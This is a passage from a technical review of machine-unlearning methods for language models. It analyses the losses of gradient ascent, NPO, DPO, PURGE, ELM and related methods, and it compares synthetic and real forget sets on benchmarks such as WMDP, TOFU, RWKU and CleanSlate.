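This is the ordinary training loss with the opposite sign. Zaradoukas and colleagues print the formula with an extra minus sign, so minimising it as printed would teach the model to answer "Carrie".

A bigger problem is that gradient ascent pushes hardest on answers the model has already stopped giving. A model scores every possible token and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the answer is a single token, the derivative of $L_{\text{GA}}$ with respect to that token's score is $1 - P$. This is 0.1 when the model gives "Carrie" a probability of 0.9, and 0.999 when the probability has fallen to 0.001.

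*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's instability to this. The paper shows that in a simple classifier, each further step on a forgotten example still moves the model by a roughly constant amount. In a language model, the result is what the paper calls catastrophic collapse, in which the output turns into gibberish. The same derivative may help explain why never-learned facts did so much damage in the TOFU experiment by Kim and colleagues. The model gives such facts almost no probability at the start, so they receive nearly the full push from the first step.

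NPO uses a loss that levels off:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss can never fall below zero, however improbable the answer becomes. As Zhou and colleagues also note, this lower bound makes training more stable. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient of $L_{\text{GA}}$ multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}, \qquad r = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}$$

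At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so NPO's first step is the same as gradient ascent's. If the probability of "Carrie" later falls to a hundredth of its original value, the weight with $\beta = 1$ is about 0.02, and training barely changes the answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is still 0.77, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

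The weight also depends on the length of the answer, because $P(y \mid x)$ is a product over all its tokens. If every token in a 200-token biography becomes 5% less probable, the probability of the whole text falls to about 0.000035 of its original value. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight drops to 0.53. The same 5% change in a two-token answer leaves the weight at 0.99. A value of $\beta$ that works for biographies may therefore be wrong for short answers, and an engineer who switches between them should retune it.

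### Offering another answer

Gradient ascent and NPO give the model nothing to put in place of "Carrie". DPO adds a preferred answer $y_w$ alongside the rejected answer $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much the preferred answer's probability has risen since the start of training, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first logarithm increases relative to the second. NPO is this loss without the preferred-answer term, up to a constant factor.

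The loss depends only on the gap between the two titles. If "Carrie" falls to a hundredth of its original probability and "The Glass Orchard" falls to half, the loss still improves, even though the model has become less likely to give the answer it was meant to prefer. The probability may have moved to a third title that nobody chose.

If the training works as intended, the model learns to state something false. Jin and colleagues observe that this encourages it to make things up more generally. The harm is small when the false statement is about a novelist's first book, but when it is about a private person, the engineer would be training the model to spread invented facts about someone who asked for privacy.

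Refusal training avoids this by using the ordinary loss on a fixed reply:

$$L_{\text{refusal}} = -\log P(\text{"I do not know the answer"} \mid x)$$

"Carrie" does not appear in the formula. Its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible replies to the question must sum to 1. Nothing in the formula lowers the probability of "Carrie" after a different prompt, such as "King's debut novel, titled", which fits the earlier result that fill-in-the-blank sentences easily got past refusal training.

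Engineers can combine any of these losses with a retain loss. This can be the ordinary loss on the retain set or a penalty that grows as the model's predictions on that set move away from the original model's.

### Scoring answers against the forbidden list

PURGE does not train on the recorded answers at all. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers during training and a program scores them. The reward for an answer $y$ is

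$$R(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ contains nothing on the forbidden list}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When an entry has several words, the reward is 0 only if the answer contains all of them. If the entry is "rich man", an answer that contains "man" but not "rich" still scores 1.

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek developed for mathematical reasoning. For each question, the model writes a group of several answers. The program then standardises each reward within its group to get the answer's advantage:

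$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group} + 10^{-8}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. The tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero. Here is an illustrative group of four answers to the question about King's first novel:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
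| "The Sun Also Rises" | 1 | +1 |
| "Carrie" | 0 | −1 |
| "It was *Carrie*, in 1974" | 0 | −1 |
| "I'm not sure" | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one of the four answers had avoided the list, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

The false title and the honest refusal receive the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favor refusing. In the examples that Zaradoukas and colleagues publish, the trained Phi-3 answers this question with "The Sun Also Rises", a novel by Ernest Hemingway. The reward can even penalize a refusal, because "I have no information about Stephen King" scores 0 if "Stephen King" is on the list.

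Now suppose that all four answers name *Carrie*. Every reward is 0, so their mean and every advantage are also 0. The model learns nothing from these answers even though all four failed, and it would also learn nothing if all four succeeded.

Such groups are common for facts the model knows well. If each answer names a forbidden item with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of four gives no signal with probability

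$$p^4 + (1-p)^4.$$

This is 12.5% when $p$ is 0.5, but 81% when it is 0.95 and 96% when it is 0.99. The best-known facts are therefore the slowest to start changing. Larger groups help. With sixteen answers, the figure for $p = 0.95$ falls to 44%. A reward with intermediate values would also help. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing reward may slow training.

Two further parts of GRPO keep each update small. For every token in an answer, let $\rho$ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Leaving out the averages over tokens and answers, training maximises

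$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - b\,\text{KL}.$$

The clip function replaces any value outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an answer has an advantage of −1, lowering a token's probability improves the objective only until $\rho$ reaches 0.8. The second term subtracts $b$ times the model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference copy. This divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more.

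### Does the theory guarantee suppression?

Zaradoukas and colleagues give a theorem on how fast forbidden output disappears. Let $p_t$ be the share of answers with a forbidden item after $t$ updates. In the version that applies to PURGE as they run it,

$$p_T \le (1 - \eta\varepsilon)^T p_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is the clipping threshold. If $\eta\varepsilon$ were 0.02, for instance, 100 updates would leave at most 13% of the original leakage, and with enough updates it would approach zero.

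The proof depends on the claim that each update multiplies the probability of every forbidden answer by at most $1-\eta\varepsilon$. Zaradoukas and colleagues say that the zero reward and the clipping guarantee this, but they do not derive it. Clipping only removes the incentive to lower a probability by more than a set amount in one update, so it does not ensure that the probability falls at all.

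The group of four zeros is a counterexample. Its advantages are all zero, so the reward term does not change the model and $p_{t+1}$ equals $p_t$. A model that always named *Carrie* would produce only such groups, so its leakage would stay at 100%, although according to the theorem it should fall to zero.

Even if the claim were true, the bound might be too slow to matter. With a typical learning rate $\eta$, such as the $2 \times 10^{-6}$ that Zaradoukas and colleagues used for NPO, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, halving the leakage would take about 1.7 million updates.

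They also give a version of the theorem in which every update mixes in a fraction $\alpha$ of the original model's behaviour. PURGE does not do this, but they use the mixture to explain why some leakage remains in practice. In the limit, this version guarantees only that leakage will be no higher than in the original model, which would be true even if the model had forgotten nothing. They count the theorem as confirmed because the average reward rose during training. That rise shows that the method reduced forbidden output on these questions, but it does not test the predicted rate.

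The second theorem limits the damage to other abilities. Let $u$ be any score from 0 to 1 for an answer to a question the model should still handle, and let $\Delta_u$ be the change in the average score. Then

$$\Delta_u \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}}.$$

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two probability distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small. Zaradoukas and colleagues report a divergence of about 0.05 for King, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{0.025} \approx 0.158$.

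The inequality is sound, but its bound is an absolute drop of 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they wrongly describe as a relative drop of about 16%. Phi-3's reasoning score before training was 0.428, so the bound would allow it to lose more than a third of that score.

The theorem also requires the divergence between whole answers, but the formula for estimating it works token by token. If 0.05 is an average per token, the divergence for a 20-token answer is about 1 and the bound rises to 0.71. For a 40-token answer, the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out.

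The penalty in the objective also doesn't keep the model close to the original in the way the theorem suggests. According to the published algorithm, PURGE replaces the reference copy with the current model at the start of each round, so the penalty limits how far the model moves within a round, but small moves can add up across rounds. The paper's appendix mentions a handful of targets whose divergence rose much higher than the rest, and the models for those targets performed worse.

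Under a third theorem, which Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge they can't test, PURGE's average loss approaches that of a model retrained without the target. The proof assumes training can adjust each answer's probability directly. Real training adjusts weights that affect many answers at once, so the theorem may not apply to it.

None of these results covers kinds of questions that the probes left out. The leakage $p_t$ is an average over the probes, so it would not change if the model still named King when asked who wrote the novel about a killer clown in a sewer. The utility bound applies only to questions on which someone has measured the divergence, and the published values seem to come from the training questions about the target. The paper's conclusion says that its bounds show forgetting beyond the training prompts, but neither main theorem proves this.

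### Flattening multiple-choice answers

In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) use the term "obfuscation" for methods that teach a model false answers, and object to them because the original knowledge may remain in the model. Their own method, DF-MCQ, trains the model to assign equal probability to every option in a multiple-choice question.

The target model first writes 20 passages about the person. A prompt with each passage then produces multiple-choice questions, 300 to 400 per person in all. One for King might offer *Carrie*, *Dracula*, *Emma*, *Dune* and *Rebecca* as titles of his first novel. If $P(c)$ is the probability that the model gives to the letter of option $c$, and there are $C$ options, the loss is the KL divergence from an even spread:

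$$L_{\text{flat}} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{1/C}$$

If the model gives *Carrie* a probability of 0.9 and each of the other four options 0.025, the loss is about 1.15. The loss falls to zero when each option has 0.2. A retain loss keeps the model's choices unchanged on similar questions about 100 other celebrities, because without it the model could learn to spread its choices evenly on every question.

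The engineer doesn't have to mark the right option, so errors in an answer key can't affect the training. The method should also do little harm where the model doesn't know the answer, because it will already give the options fairly even probabilities and the loss will be close to zero. Sun and colleagues do not test this, and a model that guesses confidently would still produce a large loss. The options must still include the right answer. If they omit *Carrie*, training can even out the probabilities of the wrong titles without affecting the right one.

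Training on letters also changed the model's answers to ordinary questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.7% of open questions about the targets, although no training example contained a refusal. Sun and colleagues see these refusals as a sign that the knowledge is gone. But they adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write a passage about the person, so part of the effect comes from this tuning.

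Their yes-or-no questions also leave some doubt about the removal. After training, the model answered "yes" to about 78% of true statements about the targets and to 58% and 66% of the false statements in two other sets. The gap may mean that some information survived, but the true set has only 23 questions, and a person's name can itself hint at a nationality or birthplace.

### Using the model's own judgement

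Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, starts from the idea that a model can tell expert writing from a beginner's. The original model reads a passage about the target three times: once as it stands, once after a prefix that attributes it to an expert, and once after a prefix that attributes it to a novice. At each position, ELM combines the three predictions for the next token $w$ into a new target for training:

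$$P^*(w) \propto P_0(w)\left(\frac{P_0(w \mid \text{novice})}{P_0(w \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the change, and $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a passage reads "King's first published novel was" and only three continuations are possible. Their probabilities are invented for this example.

| Continuation | No prefix | Expert | Novice | Target, $\eta=1$ | Target, $\eta=2$ |
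|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carrie* | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| *Dracula* | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| *Emma* | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

ELM then trains the model to match these targets. Words that an expert and a novice would use equally often have a ratio of 1, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change. Using these ratios largely removes the need to write a forbidden list.

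Gandikota and colleagues set $\eta$ to a far more extreme value, 500. If one token's ratio is 1.00 and another's is 1.01, the second gains a factor of about 145. Taken literally, the formula makes the original model's word probabilities almost irrelevant, which may be why smaller models began to write nonsense. For these models, ELM adds a loss that trains them on fluent text generated from the modified predictions. Models with 32 and 70 billion weights did not need it.

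The comparison between expert and novice mattered more for lowering accuracy on biosecurity questions than on cybersecurity questions. When random predictions replaced the target predictions, Zephyr 7B, a small chat model, still answered 57.9% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 64.4% before unlearning and 29.7% after full ELM. In cybersecurity, random targets lowered accuracy almost as much as full ELM (to 28.7% against 27.2%, where guessing gives 25%), but the model's text became incoherent.

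ELM needs long passages because the two prefixes can change little in a one-word answer. Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages of up to 700 characters for biosecurity, 1,000 for cybersecurity and 3,000 from the Harry Potter novels. An engineer who had only a name could collect similar passages by giving the target model open-ended probes, such as requests for the plot of each novel. The forbidden list could help describe the subject in the prefixes. The experiments covered no individual people, so it is unknown whether a model can imitate someone who has never heard of Stephen King as well as it imitates a novice in biology.

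### Moving the hidden states

The remaining method, Geometric Unlearning, uses no facts about the target. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, try to make the target's name trigger the internal state the model has when it does not know an answer.

Tan and colleagues first run the original model on a small set of reference prompts that it answers by refusing or expressing uncertainty. They record the hidden states, compute their average $\mu$, and find the four directions along which the states vary most. Together these directions form what they call the safe-behaviour subspace.

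GPT-5 then writes prompts that contain the target's name. Its instructions cover eight kinds of request, among them a short biography, a comparison, a summary and a piece of dialogue, and the expected answer can always be "Not sure". For each prompt, the researchers average the model's hidden states over a few tokens around the name and subtract $\mu$. They split the result $z$ into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, and minimise the sum of two losses:

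$$L_{\text{centre}} = \lVert z \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{fold}} = 2\,\frac{\lVert z_{\text{out}} \rVert^2}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

The first loss measures the squared distance from the average state of uncertainty. The second measures the share of that squared distance that lies outside the subspace. In two dimensions, if the subspace contains only the first coordinate, a state of $z = (3, 4)$ has losses of 25 and $2 \times 16/25 = 1.28$. Moving the state to $(3, 0)$ reduces the losses to 9 and 0.

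Two retain losses keep the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy. One applies to the rest of each prompt, away from the name. The other applies to prompts about other people, half of whom have names similar to the target's, for example with the same surname. Without these losses, a combined score for the model's other abilities fell from 0.591 to 0.201.

Suppression needs little training data. Tan and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 prompts per name, and ten reference prompts worked almost as well as twenty. But suppression worked best when the training prompts used the correct full name. They measured how easily the forgotten answers could be extracted on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score was 0.172 with the full name, 0.315 with a misspelling and 0.389 with an alias.

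The choice of layers to edit also matters. In Geometric Unlearning, changing only the first layer left the score at 0.498, while changing the last two layers gave 0.172. ELM, by contrast, works best in early layers, and Jin and colleagues also had more success there. The difference makes sense because Geometric Unlearning aims for a state that leads directly to a refusal, and the last layers have the most direct influence on the next word.

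The losses act only around the name, so the training never covers questions whose answer is King's name, such as "Who wrote *The Shining*?" The prompts are also unlike most real questions, because GPT-5's instructions require the surrounding content to be fictional or unverifiable. The sample prompts ask for things like an invented quotation or a 30-day plan. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well on indirect references and on contexts the prompts do not cover.

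### What to collect from the probes

The engineer should therefore choose a method before writing the probes, or at least before recording the answers. The last column of the table below shows what the formulas imply if the forget set includes a fact that the target model never learned. No experiment has compared all eight methods in this case.

| Method | Material needed about the target | Likely effect of a never-learned fact |
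|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Recorded answers, short or long | A nearly full push from the first step |
| NPO | Recorded answers, short or long | The same at first, then less |
| DPO | Recorded answers, each with an invented alternative | The model may learn the invention |
| Refusal training | Questions only | The model learns to admit that it does not know |
| PURGE | Questions and a forbidden list | No signal if its guesses are not on the list |
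| DF-MCQ | Questions with plausible options, but no answer key | Little change if its choices are already even |
| ELM | Long passages and a description of the subject | Little change if the expert and novice predictions agree |
| Geometric Unlearning | The name in varied contexts, with no facts | Does not arise |

The methods require very different amounts of text. In the RWKU data for Phi-3, Zaradoukas and colleagues counted about 298,000 tokens per target for gradient ascent and for NPO, and 616,000 for DPO, which needs both a true and an invented description. By their ratios, PURGE needed roughly 13,000 and refusal training slightly more. Much of this gap comes from using biographies instead of short answers, so an engineer who gave NPO only the recorded answers to the probes would also need far less text. The counts also cover only text prepared in advance, so they exclude the new group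 of answers that PURGE must generate each time it trains on a question.

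## Do synthetic forget sets work as well as real documents?

For broad topics such as biosecurity, a language model can write forget sets that work nearly as well as real documents. For the Harry Potter novels, synthetic text has worked better than excerpts from the books. But the results vary widely with the target model, the unlearning method and its settings. The main comparisons also do not cover real people such as King.

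### Textbook text and expert collections

The standard real documents for biosecurity and cybersecurity come from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark that pairs forget sets with multiple-choice tests. Its biosecurity set consists of research papers on biological threats, and its cybersecurity set consists of passages found by keyword search on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Zhu and colleagues say building such collections may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They compared the WMDP sets with their GPT-4o-mini textbooks, using two target models and three unlearning methods. The table shows accuracy on the biosecurity questions, where guessing would score 25%.

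| Target model and method | Before | After, with research papers | After, with textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RMU | 67.5% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 7B, representation rerouting | 67.5% | 28.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | 67.5% | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, representation rerouting | 71.0% | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 71.0% | 56.7% | 45.0% |

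Which forget set worked better depended on the model and the unlearning method. With RMU, the textbook and the research papers did equally well on Mistral, but the textbook left much of Llama 3's knowledge intact. With ELM, the textbook lowered Llama 3's accuracy further than the research papers did.

Zhu and colleagues also tried other sources as forget sets: lists of key facts generated by GPT-4o-mini, documents filtered by subject from public corpora, and, for cybersecurity, write-ups of hacking competitions. The next table shows the utility score $U$, averaged over all six combinations of model and method. The score rewards forgetting and penalises loss of general ability.

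| Forget set | Kind of text | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Real | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Textbook | Synthetic | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Key facts | Synthetic | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Filtered documents | Real | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Hacking write-ups | Real | – | 4.3 |

Real text is therefore not automatically better than synthetic text. The write-ups did worst, and using them with RMU cut Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 50.2% to 4.5%.

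The textbook leads in cybersecurity only because the WMDP set failed in one combination, when it was used with representation rerouting on Mistral. It reduced the model's mathematics score to 3.7% and its utility to 1.98. Without that combination, average utility is nearly tied, at 17.6 for WMDP and 16.8 for the textbook. In biosecurity, the research papers' lead is more convincing because they had higher utility in five of the six combinations.

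All of these scores come after tuning. For each combination, Zhu and colleagues tried many settings and averaged the results of the three with the highest utility. For RMU, the ranges and random seeds they list allow 72 runs per forget set. They chose the settings partly by accuracy on the same WMDP questions they used for the reported scores. This treats every forget set alike, but an engineer who has only a name has no such test and would need to reserve some probes for tuning and others for the final check.

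### The novels as a forget set

For Harry Potter, the real documents were excerpts from the novels. The synthetic textbook had higher utility than the excerpts in all six combinations, averaging 28.05 against 15.94.

The published scores contain some errors. In two combinations, the individual test results for the textbook are identical to those for the novels, although the utility scores differ. In a third, the paper reports a 37.9% loss of general ability for the novels, but the individual results imply about 3%. Correcting this would raise the novels' utility from 13.63 to about 30, close to the textbook's 31.64. The textbook still scores higher in the other three combinations, two of them by a wide margin.

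With RMU on Llama 3, for example, the novels lowered accuracy on questions about Harry Potter from 75.6% to 36.8%, and the textbook lowered it to 26.2%. The novels also cut the mathematics score from 75.3% to 20.6%, while the textbook left it at 73.3%. One possible reason is that a page of a novel contains few facts of the kind tested and a lot of ordinary English, so training against it would disturb the model's general language ability more than its knowledge of the plot. The retain set may also have contributed, because it came from Wikipedia and would have done little to preserve the model's ability to handle narrative prose.

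The test covered only facts about the stories, not whether the models could still recite the novels. Training on a textbook that contains none of Rowling's sentences cannot directly suppress them. A publisher who wants a model to stop reproducing a book would need a different experiment.

### Text from the target model

Xu and colleagues repeated the WMDP comparison on Llama 3 8B and added a forget set that the model itself had generated through BiForget. Besides RMU and ELM, they used OBLIVIATE, an earlier method from their group that combines masking, distillation (training one model to imitate another) and constraints on factual consistency. Before unlearning, the model answered 71.1% of the biosecurity questions and 47.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly.

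| Topic and method | WMDP documents | Textbook | BiForget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, RMU | 28.4% | 33.0% | 26.5% |
| Biosecurity, ELM | 32.2% | 60.2% | 29.3% |
| Biosecurity, OBLIVIATE | 32.1% | 59.2% | 24.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 26.3% | 27.2% | 28.6% |
| Cybersecurity, ELM | 27.1% | 45.3% | 33.9% |
| Cybersecurity, OBLIVIATE | 25.7% | 28.0% | 26.5% |

With all three methods, BiForget worked better than the research papers in biosecurity but worse than the GitHub passages in cybersecurity. Xu and colleagues again attribute the cybersecurity result to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject. A shortage of text cannot be the cause, since the BiForget cybersecurity set had 9,403 chunks and the WMDP set had 1,000.

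The textbook does much worse here than in the original experiments, at least with ELM. Both teams used the same model and list the same ranges of settings for RMU and ELM. The next table compares their biosecurity results. Both tested general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which the model scored 63.8% before unlearning in both studies.

| Method and forget set | Textbook study: biosecurity | Textbook study: general | BiForget study: biosecurity | BiForget study: general |
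|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, research papers | 27.8% | 59.7% | 28.4% | 59.1% |
| RMU, textbook | 49.2% | 59.7% | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| ELM, research papers | 56.7% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 61.6% |
| ELM, textbook | 45.0% | 50.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |

Much of the disagreement over the textbook seems to come from how strongly each group trained. Xu and colleagues got more forgetting and more damage than Zhu and colleagues with RMU, and less of both with ELM. Training strength does not explain the ELM result for the research papers, where Xu and colleagues got far more forgetting with slightly less damage. They do not say how they chose among the settings. They also report one general score for both topics, so they may have unlearned the two at once, whereas Zhu and colleagues treated them separately.

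Under ELM, the textbook beat the research papers by 12 points in one study and lost by 28 in the other, so a lead of a few points for any forget set is weak evidence until another team has reproduced it. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) identify inconsistent evaluation as a general obstacle to comparing unlearning methods and present a shared testing framework to reduce it.

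For Harry Potter, Xu and colleagues used MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation), a benchmark that provides a target model trained on the novels and a reference model retrained without them. The reference model scored 74.5 on knowledge that unlearning should preserve, and the unlearned models scored far lower.

| Method | Novels | Textbook | BiForget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
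| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 12.0 | 9.2 | 20.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 14.5 | 9.3 | 20.8 |
| OBLIVIATE | 9.1 | 5.6 | 15.6 |

BiForget did best in the three cases where the model kept a useful amount of knowledge, but even its highest score is little more than a quarter of the reference. Some models also scored zero on questions about the novels, where the retrained model scores 28.9. A model that had never read the books would still answer some of those questions correctly, so a score of zero suggests that the training broke the model.

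This affects the evidence for BiForget's second stage. Xu and colleagues removed its tougher prompts and memorised text, then measured how easily an attacker could tell which texts the model had trained on. A score of zero is ideal, and scores between −5 and 5 count as acceptable.

| Version of BiForget | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Complete | −15.08 |
| Without the tougher prompts | −22.66 |
| Without the memorised text | −21.67 |
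| Without either | −24.46 |

Both steps helped, and without them the result matched that of the novels themselves (−24.49). But the experiment used plain gradient ascent, which had reduced utility to zero or nearly zero in every version for which Xu and colleagues report it. The extra text changed what an attacker could infer from a broken model, and the benefit might differ for a working one.

The TOFU results are more favourable. TOFU provides a real forget set, the exact questions and answers from which the model learned about the invented authors. BiForget keeps those items and adds the model's own rewordings. TOFU measures forget quality as the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on data about the authors. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the two models differ.

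Adding the rewordings raised forget quality in all 15 combinations of five methods and three set sizes. On the smallest set, gradient ascent went from 0.01 to 0.14, NPO from 0.27 to 0.33 and OBLIVIATE from 0.08 to 0.92. Nine of the 15 values crossed the conventional 0.05 threshold, though two of those came from gradient ascent models with almost no utility left (0.12 and 0.08).

The rewordings also at least doubled the number of examples. Xu and colleagues do not mention shortening the training, and unless they did, the models received more updates as well as more varied text. Repeating each original item as many times as it was reworded would separate the two effects.

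### A short list against long texts

RWKU provides no real forget set for its 200 famous people, so experiments on it can only compare one kind of synthetic material with another. Zaradoukas and colleagues trained PURGE on short questions and a forbidden list, and NPO on long descriptions that the target model had written. NPO's material was about 22 times as long as PURGE's. The Phi-3 scores are averages over the people in the experiment, and lower scores mean more forgetting.

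| Test about the target | Before | PURGE | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank | 0.483 | 0.428 | 0.296 | 0.467 |
| Questions | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.257 | 0.488 |
| Adversarial | 0.601 | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.584 |

On plain questions, NPO lowered the score 2.6 times as much as PURGE did, although Zaradoukas and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable. NPO also removed more neighbouring knowledge, lowering the score on related questions by 0.081, compared with 0.013 for PURGE. Part of NPO's advantage may therefore come from stronger training overall.

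They attribute the gap to NPO's more comprehensive forget set. This is plausible, because a biography can mention many facts that PURGE had no questions about. But the two methods also use different losses, and they didn't try training NPO on the short answers or drawing PURGE's forbidden list from the biographies. Either test would show how much of the gap comes from the text itself.

The weak result for gradient ascent is poor evidence about the biographies as training material, because Zaradoukas and colleagues ran that method with a learning rate of $6 \times 10^{-8}$, about 1/33 of the rate they used for NPO, and the model hardly changed. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) used the target model's own answers about a small group of real people as its forget set, and gradient ascent and NPO both suppressed the content. However, most of the resulting models scored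 only 21 to 28 for general utility, against a benchmark of 61.38. The effect of these two losses therefore depends heavily on how they are applied.

The choice of method also matters when an outside model writes the data. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) used OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6-Luna to write forget and retain sets for the RWKU targets, then trained Llama 3 8B towards refusals. The trained model's average score on questions about the targets was 34% lower than with the next-best method. Generated data can therefore support strong suppression on RWKU, but this result doesn't show how real documents about the same people would perform.

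On TOFU, where real data exist, PURGE achieved little. With a Llama 3.2 model of one billion weights, it raised forget quality from $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{-19}$. In baseline results from the framework of Dorna and colleagues, NPO reached $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ and the best method $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. All of these values are far below 0.05, so every method failed the test. PURGE's truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of wrong and right answers, moved only from 0.475 to 0.484, while a model never trained on the forget data scores 0.627. General utility was also almost unchanged (0.599), which suggests that the training barely altered the model.

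### How a work spreads through a corpus

A developer with access to the training corpus could search it for the target instead of generating text. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* with a benchmark called CleanSlate, which covers 4,616 songs from the American Billboard charts and 50 books. The model should stop reproducing particular works word for word but still be able to answer questions about their content.

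The words of a popular song appear in many places besides lyrics sites. For Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", Jha and colleagues found a Python file that stores the lyrics, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a programming answer that uses the lines as filler, and a restaurant review that works the chorus into a description of a sandwich. They call the full set of such passages the work's corpus footprint.

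To measure it, they look for runs of consecutive words that occur in both the work and the corpus:

$$\text{coverage}_N = \frac{\text{words of the work that lie in a shared run of at least } N \text{ words}}{\text{all words of the work}}$$

In a corpus used for a late stage of training the Olmo 3 models, Astley's song had 94.2% coverage for runs of five words and 56.4% for runs of 25. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Short runs often match by chance, so the 25-word figure is better evidence of copying. The measure misses translations, paraphrases and copies with small changes in punctuation.

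Text can spread quickly online. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on December 31, 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics in 50-word runs, some of which appeared more than ten thousand times.

A corpus can also contain text from a work written after the corpus was collected. About a fifth of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" appears, in runs of seven words, in a corpus older than the song, because the lyrics quote a poem from 1910. Models can also predict parts of a song they could not have been trained on. Two models older than The Weeknd's "Drive" gave high probabilities to parts of its chorus, because each repetition makes the next one easy to guess.

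Searching for official copies would miss most of a footprint, and deleting every match would remove other people's poems, reviews and code. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that synthetic forget sets may not capture the complexity and ambiguity of real text. For example, a model asked to write about Astley's song would probably not produce the sandwich review.

### Searching the corpus for a forget set

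For each target model, Jha and colleagues requested 50 works that it could partly reproduce (38 for one of the Olmo models, which had memorised fewer). They split each work into overlapping 200-character passages, gave the model the first half of each, and counted the passage as extractable if the second half met the one-in-a-thousand threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for books. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 599 of 8,513 passages from the requested works and 11,130 of about four million from the rest.

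Two methods were used to build forget sets from real documents. BM25, a standard search method, ranks documents by the distinctive words they share with the work to be forgotten. Exact matching finds the longest stretches of text that the corpus and the work have in common. As a stress test, the model was also trained directly on every passage of the requested works that the evaluation would use. This is unrealistic as a method, but it shows what happens when finding the text is not a problem.

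The table gives the average reduction in extractable passages for six models with SimNPO, the NPO variant, along with the change on six tests of general ability.

| Source of the forget set | Requested works | Other works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, early training text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 points |
| BM25, late training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 points |
| Exact matching, late training text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 points |
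| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 points |

On average, searching for real documents suppressed slightly more of the works outside the request than of the requested works, but results varied widely between models. With BM25 on the early text, extractable passages from the requested works fell by 43.1% in Olmo 3 32B and by 1.0% in Olmo 3 7B.

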